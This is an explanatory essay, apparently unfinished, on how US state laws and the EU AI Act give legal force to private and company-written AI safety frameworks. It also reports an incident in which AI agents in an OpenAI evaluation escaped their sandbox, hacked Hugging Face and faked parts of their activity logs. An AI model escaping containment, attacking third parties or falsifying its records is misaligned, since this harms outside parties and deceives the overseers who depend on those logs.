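# Private AI safety standards in law, and the risk of circular deference

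## What does it mean for a law to adopt a private standard?

Legislatures often give legal force to technical rules that others wrote. A familiar example in the United States is the model building code published by the International Code Council, a private non-profit association, which covers fire exits, structural loads, stair widths and other matters. States seldom write a building code from scratch. Instead, a state's legislature or building agency adopts a short provision that names the Council's code, usually with some local amendments, and builders are then legally required to follow it.

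A law adopts a private standard when it gives the standard legal force by citing it instead of copying out its text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Under a 1979 rule in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of regulations, incorporated material counts as though the journal had printed it in full.

Several recent laws on advanced AI rely on outside texts instead of stating how safe a model must be. Some point to technical standards or to codes that industry helped to write, and some require a developer to write its own safety policy and follow it. How much control a legislature gives up this way depends most on who writes the text, but also on whether the text can change after the law has passed and on what happens to a company that departs from it.

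### Fixed and moving references

A static reference adopts one fixed edition of a document. A dynamic reference adopts whatever the document contains from time to time.

US federal agencies use static references. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), the set of rules at Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits each incorporation to the edition that the Office's director has approved and excludes later amendments. The agency must give the document's title, date, edition, author and publisher, and make clear that the document is a requirement. It must also summarise the document for readers of the new rule and explain how they can obtain a copy. If the private body later publishes a new edition, the law does not change until the agency publishes a notice and amends its regulation. A public official therefore reviews each change before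 it binds anyone, but the law can fall behind the field.

A state statute that required builders to follow the model code "as amended from time to time" would be a dynamic reference. The Council could then change that state's law by publishing a new edition, and some state constitutions restrict such transfers of power. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, has a comparable effect, although it does not use the formal language of incorporation. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Because the developer must comply with its own framework, its legal duty changes when it revises that framework. Such revisions are frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists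 nine versions of the AI developer Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026.

### The federal preference for consensus standards

Congress has told federal agencies to prefer private standards to their own. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 wrote into law a policy that dates from the Reagan administration, according to the International Code Council's *OMB Finalizes OMB A-119 Guidance* (2016). The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) sets out how agencies are to apply the act. An agency must use a "voluntary consensus standard" instead of one the government writes for itself, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that uses the government's standard instead must report its reasons.

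The circular favours standards from consensus bodies over others that companies or trade groups publish. To qualify as a consensus body, an organisation must open its process to interested parties, keep it balanced so that no single interest dominates, give participants due process and a route of appeal, and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. The circular's definition of a standard excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional rules of personal conduct. The balance requirement alone would rule out a safety policy that one AI company writes for itself, since a single interest controls the whole text. An agency may still use standards from other sources where no suitable consensus standard exists, but it then lacks the assurance that the consensus process was meant to give.

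Under the circular, agencies also keep their authority to determine the level of acceptable risk and set the level of protection. The Office of Management and Budget suggests using private standards for matters such as test methods, sampling procedures and protocols. It advises that standards of measurement, which rest mainly on empirical work, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. It also asks agencies to review the standards they have incorporated every three to five years, which partly addresses the problem of outdated editions.

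So under the federal model, private experts may work out how to measure the strength of a beam, while a public authority is responsible for deciding how strong the beam has to be. In practice, a building code contains both the measurement method and the required strength, and the state is responsible for both when it adopts an edition of the code. This model does not bind state legislatures, which have passed the main American laws on advanced AI.

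### Degrees of legal force

Laws that cite a private standard can differ in what a company gains by following it or risks by ignoring it. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, collects American examples ranging from a binding duty to a mere duty to report.

The strongest form of adoption is a direct duty. Montana requires those who deploy AI in critical infrastructure to implement a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed, went further and required deployers to run a risk management programme in line with a recognised framework.

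A presumption of compliance lets a company choose how to comply but makes following a particular standard legally safer than the alternatives. A Washington bill, HB 2157, would presume that a company meets the statute if it follows either of two named frameworks. If such a presumption is rebuttable, anyone challenging the company has to show that it failed to comply with the law even though it followed the standard. European harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have this kind of effect.

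An affirmative defence applies later, once a company faces enforcement, and the company must raise and prove it. Texas lets a company defend itself this way by proving that it complied with a recognised risk management framework, but the law does not presume that it complied.

Private standards can also serve as evidence of due care, even without a statute. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may consider what the industry's guidelines recommended. A South Carolina appeals court called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative" on that question, while a federal court in Florida admitted advisory guidelines but declined to treat them as conclusive. Fryc argues that AI frameworks are already becoming the baseline for reasonable conduct in this way. The two decisions establish the general rule, but they concern a school district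 and a cruise line, so its application to AI is still a prediction, though a plausible one.

The weakest way for a law to use a private standard is to require only disclosure. California requires large developers to publish whether and how far they build national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to describe how they "handle" such standards. On that reading, a developer could say that it makes very little use of these standards and still meet this particular duty.

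The same document can thus have different legal effects in different states. Colorado's original act used one set of frameworks both in a duty for deployers and in a defence against the state's attorney general, before a state working group proposed removing the references. The statutes also tend to define loosely which frameworks qualify. Colorado and Texas both accept any other "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, and most of the pending bills that Fryc reviewed do not specify who decides which frameworks those are. One exception is a New York bill, S 1169, which would let the attorney general decide.

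### Three kinds of text

The documents that these laws cite differ a good deal in their authorship, and the general word "standard" hides this.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, after a consensus process in which national standards organisations voted on the text. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation's management system meets these requirements, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

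The AI Risk Management Framework is a "private standard" only in a loose sense, because it was published by a US federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Released in 2023 for voluntary use, it divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. State legislatures cite the framework alongside ISO/IEC 42001 because the framework is well known and free to read.

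A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework". The developer alone writes, approves and amends it. Once a law requires the developer to follow its framework, the framework becomes a self-authored standard, a rule that the regulated party has written for itself.

Most safety frameworks share a structure that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes as nested if-then commitments: if tests find that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company applies certain safeguards. The biological and chemical section of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, is an example. OpenAI describes a threat, sets a capability threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives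 novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it needs safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. An internal group reviews and approves the threat models behind the thresholds.

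This example sets a fairly specific threshold, but it defines an adequate response only by the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 and found that they varied on important points. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven committed to testing for a model's full capabilities, to avoid underestimating them. All twelve included some form of deployment safeguard and accountability, and a provision for updating the policy. At least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced the version that METR compared.

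A more basic gap is that many frameworks do not state how much risk the company will tolerate, so the reader has to infer it from the response the company promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, concluded that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking capabilities to it, and choosing safeguards accordingly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which lists capabilities that could pose serious risks but leaves their thresholds and safeguards to "a future iteration of this policy". This delay is understandable because nobody knew in advance what they would look like. But a law that requires the developer to follow this text does not yet require any definite thresholds or safeguards for those capabilities.

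### Where safety frameworks came from

The practice began as a voluntary measure. In September 2023 METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, published a proposal for what it called responsible scaling policies. A developer would specify which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked for five things:

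- limits, meaning the test results that would show it was unsafe to go on;
- the protections necessary to contain catastrophic risks;
- procedures for catching early warning signs;
- a commitment to pause if capabilities passed the limits and protections could not keep up;
- accountability, including room for outside criticism and a check on hasty changes to the policy.

The first company policy appeared a week before the proposal. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September, and in its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the policy. ARC Evals had by then been advising several parties on the idea.

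Governments took it up at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to publish policies of this sort. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published theirs. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published no safety framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI; IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Companies faced no legal penalty for missing these voluntary commitments.

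In its original proposal for such policies, METR said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It revised this passage in October 2023 after readers worried that it meant the opposite. METR hoped the policies would give regulators tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire. It also warned against simply copying the policies into law, because outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

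That plan depended on someone outside the companies writing the higher standard. A statute that orders each developer to follow its own framework makes the promise enforceable, but it takes its content from the companies and so provides no outside standard to measure them against.

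## How do American state laws make company safety frameworks binding?

California was the first state to make companies' safety frameworks legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a more demanding bill, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that bill would have required developers to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits and maintain a kill switch. SB 53 left out the audits and the kill switch. It relies on what each developer writes about its own safety work and on the state's power to enforce it.

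The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines this as a company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A framework has to deal with catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

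The legislature decided how large a harm must be to count, but not how likely such a harm may be before a developer must hold a model back.

### Four verbs and a loose object

The central duty is in section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the codified text.

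The duty to write means a company can no longer rely on unwritten habits. The duty to implement requires it to put its procedures into operation, so a company that published a testing plan but never assigned anyone to run the tests would break the law. The duty to comply applies to individual decisions. If a framework promises certain safeguards before the release of any model above a given threshold, releasing one without them violates state law. The act's official summary omits the verb "comply", but the operative section includes it, and the penalty section separately covers a developer that fails to comply "with its own frontier AI framework". Kodama and Chen (2026) accordingly treat a framework's commitments, including those on security, as legally binding in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide METR published for staff at AI companies.

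Publishing the framework lets outsiders compare what a developer promised with what it does. But the developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the public may not see all of the text that binds the company. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

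The requirements for the framework's content are much less strict. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The next three are the core of risk assessment: the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, and the review of those mitigations before the company releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The other six are outside evaluators, updates to the framework, the security of model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), the response to safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

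A developer can describe its approach to all ten items at almost any level of ambition. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company picks them. The item on reviewing mitigations uses the word "adequacy", but the act does not define it and the developer does the reviewing. The act requires the developer only to describe how it deals with national and international standards, though some summaries make the law sound stricter. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says the frameworks must "show alignment with" those standards.

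The legislature explained this choice in its findings. In finding (l), it declared that the major developers had already established "the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice", but it complained that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. The act therefore makes an existing practice compulsory for every large developer, including any that had not adopted it. This creates an odd overlap, because developers must explain in their frameworks how they incorporate the industry's best practices, and the legislature has named frameworks as one of those practices.

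### Revisions, false statements and penalties

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The act does not define "material" or require advance notice or approval. It also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could presumably cite competitive pressure if that was the true reason.

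The act bars every frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief with no sensible basis offers no protection. This is one of the few places where the act uses reasonableness, a standard that a court applies from outside the company, and it applies to the company's statements about its safeguards rather than to the safeguards themselves.

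These bans apply to more material because a large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that finds a serious danger therefore cannot leave out the result, though it may redact details.

The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, one such penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations. If a company skips a promised safeguard for six months, a court might find one violation, one per model, or one per day. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty. Employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers or breaches, but the act gives the public no comparable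 right.

The act's penalty section names only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on each new model, report safety incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no civil penalty under the act if it fails to. This may be an oversight, or it may be a deliberate concession to smaller firms, as the act's findings refer to sparing companies "behind the frontier".

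### A developer that promises little

A made-up case illustrates the limits of these provisions. Suppose a large developer publishes a short framework. It promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons, using tests it considers suitable. A committee of executives will review the results before release and apply whatever mitigations it judges appropriate. The company monitors outside standards and uses them where it finds them helpful, and it does not currently use outside evaluators. The framework covers the remaining matters in similar terms.

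The company's tests then show that a new model gives novices substantial help towards making a pathogen. The committee meets, decides that the existing content filter is an appropriate mitigation, and releases the model, and the Attorney General sues.

A claim that the company broke its framework would probably fail, because the company ran the tests, the committee reviewed them, and the company applied the mitigation the committee chose. The state could try to prove that the meeting was a sham or that nobody on the committee really formed a judgement, but it could not win by proving that the judgement was poor, because the company never promised that the committee would judge well.

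The state would have a better argument that the document is not a proper framework. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a promise to do whatever seems appropriate is hardly a protocol. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally. But the legislature declared that its intent was "to create more transparency", and none of the ten items sets a minimum. The text is also unclear on whether a company that uses no outside evaluators has described how it "approaches" using them. No court has ruled on these questions yet, but one would probably reject a page of pure reassurance and accept a document with some real procedure in it, however weak.

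The ban on false statements would apply if the company had announced that the model posed no serious biological risk. The company would have difficulty showing that this statement was reasonable, given its own test results. If it had instead reported the results accurately and explained that it considered the filter sufficient, it would face little risk under this provision.

The company's greatest legal risk comes from laws other than SB 53. Under section 5(c), the act's duties add to duties under other laws and do not replace them. Following a weak framework is therefore no defence if people harmed by the model sue for negligence, and they could cite other developers' stricter frameworks as evidence of what reasonable care requires. They might also cite finding (p), where the legislature observed that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". That finding does not create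 a duty by itself, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that the legislature meant the framework to replace due care.

A second developer might promise to have every model independently tested and fail to do so once. SB 53 would expose this developer to a penalty even if its model were much safer than the first developer's. The penalty depends on whether a developer does what it promised, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less.

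### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation of this kind came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework required for such models, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The safeguards were meant to protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI answered that it needed them only where high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The quoted phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI issued with the model. The company conceded that the framework itself was "ambiguous"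 on the point.

OpenAI also maintained that the model lacked this autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous.

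Because the framework was public and binding, an outside group could make a specific accusation that, a few months earlier, would have been only a complaint about broken promises. But the argument was about what OpenAI had meant, and hardly touched on whether the model was safe enough to release. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts might read it against OpenAI, as they often read ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them, or they might give weight to the company's later clarification. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a breach of the framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

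A second test came in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Three of the act's four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

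*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the public broadcaster KQED, attributed the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The exclusion is narrower than that account suggests. It applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was measuring its models' skill at hacking. Mission Local reported that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, so the fourth category arguably applied, but the emergency office's reading is the official one so far.

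Guidance from the state has otherwise been thin. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing from the law's early months, noted that the emergency office had posted only contact details while it prepared a reporting system, and that the act does not define when a company "discovers" an incident. After the hack, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". None of this concerns the content of frameworks, and the act does not direct any agency to approve them or set their minimum terms. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which affect who has to write a framework but not what it must contain. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,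 who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company and wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law, but did not name SB 53. Bonta sued on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful as well as unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state might still rely on a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful acts.

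The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public", and that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The state also says OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

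To decide the nuisance claim in this suit, the court may have to weigh the danger that OpenAI's testing posed to others against its social value. SB 53 leaves that question to the developer, but OpenAI's framework does not determine the court's answer. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. It is also asking for injunctions, which could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine. No penalty under that section was publicly known by mid-November.

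California's politicians and companies have begun to discuss a stronger law. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. One expert suggested that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that two days after the Attorney General sued, the state published recommendations for legislation with safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. These are still proposals, and the existing act lets each company set its own standard.

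### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature at first set its own standard. The version of the RAISE Act that passed both houses in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer also had to write a safety protocol describing "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

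Under that version, the Attorney General could have sued the developer in the made-up case for releasing the model at all. Keeping its own weak promises would not have been enough to protect the company, because a court would have decided which risks were unreasonable. The objection to such a rule is that developers cannot know in advance where a court will draw the line, particularly for harms that have never happened. Much of the evidence of what is reasonable would also have come from the practice of other developers, although the court, which is outside the industry, would still have made the final judgement.

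Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's. The amended version, in force from 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deployment and centres on a framework that the developer writes and must follow. The maximum penalty falls to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kodama and Chen note that the act remains stricter than SB 53 in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to write more detailed frameworks. New York's verb, "handle", arguably requires a fuller account of actual practice than California's "approaches", but neither sets a level of safety. More detailed frameworks would still help an enforcer, because breach of a specific promise is easier to prove than breach of a vague one.

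Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes a framework duty much like California's. It applies to developers above the same computing power and revenue thresholds, and their frameworks must cover risk thresholds, mitigations, deployment review, model security, outside evaluations, incident response and governance. Developers must review the framework every year and publish material updates within 30 days. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of compliance with the framework.

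Illinois's requirement that developers have a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028, but its ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk and framework compliance starts a year earlier. During 2027, a developer could therefore break Illinois law by materially misrepresenting its compliance with a framework that Illinois does not yet require.

| Law | Who sets the risk thresholds | What the state can enforce | Maximum penalty |
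|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Publication, compliance with the developer's own framework, truthful statements, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The developer in its protocol, subject to a ban on unreasonable risk | The protocol, reasonable protections and the ban on unsafe deployment | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
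| New York, RAISE Act from January 2027 | The developer | Publication, compliance with the developer's own framework, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The framework duty, audits, truthful statements, incident reports | Civil enforcement by the Attorney General alone |

### Outside standards as a defence or a factor

Other states' AI laws refer to documents that the defendant did not write, chiefly the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. These laws mostly cover ordinary uses of AI rather than catastrophic risk.

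Texas prohibits a short list of harmful practices, such as developing a system with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company that substantially complies with the NIST profile for generative AI or a comparable framework has a defence, but only if it discovers its own violation through an internal review. The statute makes a dynamic reference to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change the terms of the defence by publishing a new edition.

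Under Montana law, a deployer's risk management policy for AI in critical infrastructure must consider outside standards and be reasonable. A deployer could study the standards and depart from them, but it would then have to defend its policy as reasonable. This gives a court a test for the policy besides the deployer's own words.

Colorado's original AI Act, from 2024, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI systems that make or influence important decisions about people, in fields such as employment, housing and credit. The act referred to recognised frameworks, such as those from NIST and ISO, in both a duty and a defence, and the defence was open to a company that found and cured a violation. The state has since replaced the act and dropped these references, as a working group had proposed. This removes both a company's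 obligation to keep in line with NIST or ISO and the legal reward for doing so.

SB 53 offers no such defence, even to a developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 to the letter. Adopting the Texas or Colorado approach would bring in text written outside the company, but neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how safe a model has to be. A developer could satisfy either one and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

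## How does European law give effect to industry standards for AI?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states its safety requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to other documents. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a lift, can follow technical standards from Europe's official standards bodies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote at the invitation of the Commission, the EU's executive. The legal duties stay in the Act, so a provider may comply without following the standards or the Code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets those duties.

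### How a standard becomes a harmonised standard

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most are broad. Article 9, for example, requires a provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but does not define how much risk is acceptable. Harmonised standards turn such requirements into procedures and tests.

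The process starts with a formal request from the Commission. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act, and listed the subjects they had to cover. The two associations gave the work to a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Experts nominated by the national organisations write the drafts, and many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards. The national organisations then comment on each draft and vote on the final text.

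When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 40 of the Act gives the standard its legal effect only after this citation. That effect is a rebuttable presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers. The citation names a dated edition, so the reference is static. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a cited standard forms part of EU law, although a private body wrote it.

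Following the standard is voluntary, but the Act gives providers good reasons to do so. For example, a provider of a biometric system may assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards in full, but otherwise must pay an outside body to do so.

Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights. It may do so only if it has cited no suitable standard and expects none within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Without this power, the standards bodies could hold up part of the law by doing nothing. The Commission would still find the power difficult to use, since it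 would need much the same expertise that the committee has.

### One standard so far, and a delay

The standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing from earlier that year, said the lack of finished standards and official guidance was making this date unrealistic for many businesses. The EU then postponed the duties in a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

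The delay shows that a legislature can depend on private bodies for the timing of a law as well as its content. The EU had written the requirements and fixed the date, but when the standards were late, it postponed the date instead of enforcing the requirements without standards. The Commission was partly responsible for the delay, because its own guidance was also late.

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The presumption covers only that article, so a provider must still show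 separately that its system is accurate, robust and secure enough, and it has no harmonised standard to rely on for that yet.

The Commission has also limited what a provider can gain from following standards. Under some product laws, a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards may check its own product instead of using an outside assessor. The same Mondaq briefing reports that, in draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission said this option does not take the AI in such products out of the high-risk category, as some companies had hoped it would.

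On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

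Article 55 gives providers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from developing the models. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

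These duties bind every provider in the group but don't specify which tests to run or how much risk may remain. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that supply these details. The final Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's page about the Code, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers subject to Article 55.

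Signing the Code has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for these models exists, but only a harmonised standard would bring a presumption of conformity. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a company had breached the Act even if it had kept every commitment in the Code.

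A provider may also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025. It must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not define "adequate", but in guidelines from July 2025 the Commission suggested that such a provider might compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Code is therefore likely to become the usual benchmark even for companies that rejected it, although the law requires them to comply only with the Act.

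### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, rather than companies, to draft the Code. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups behind the safety chapter.

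Companies took part in the process. The chairs' introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society, and three rounds of feedback. It lists "industry best practice" and providers' experience among the influences on the text, along with research on AI governance and international approaches. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Providers could therefore argue for changes and supply technical evidence that few others had, but they had no vote on the final text.

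The Code takes its basic structure, a safety framework with capability thresholds and matching safeguards, from the companies' own policies. The chairs added requirements that many of the companies' policies lacked.

The AI Office retains some influence over the Code's content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance on its concepts. Signatories agree to interpret the safety chapter in line with any such guidance.

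### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

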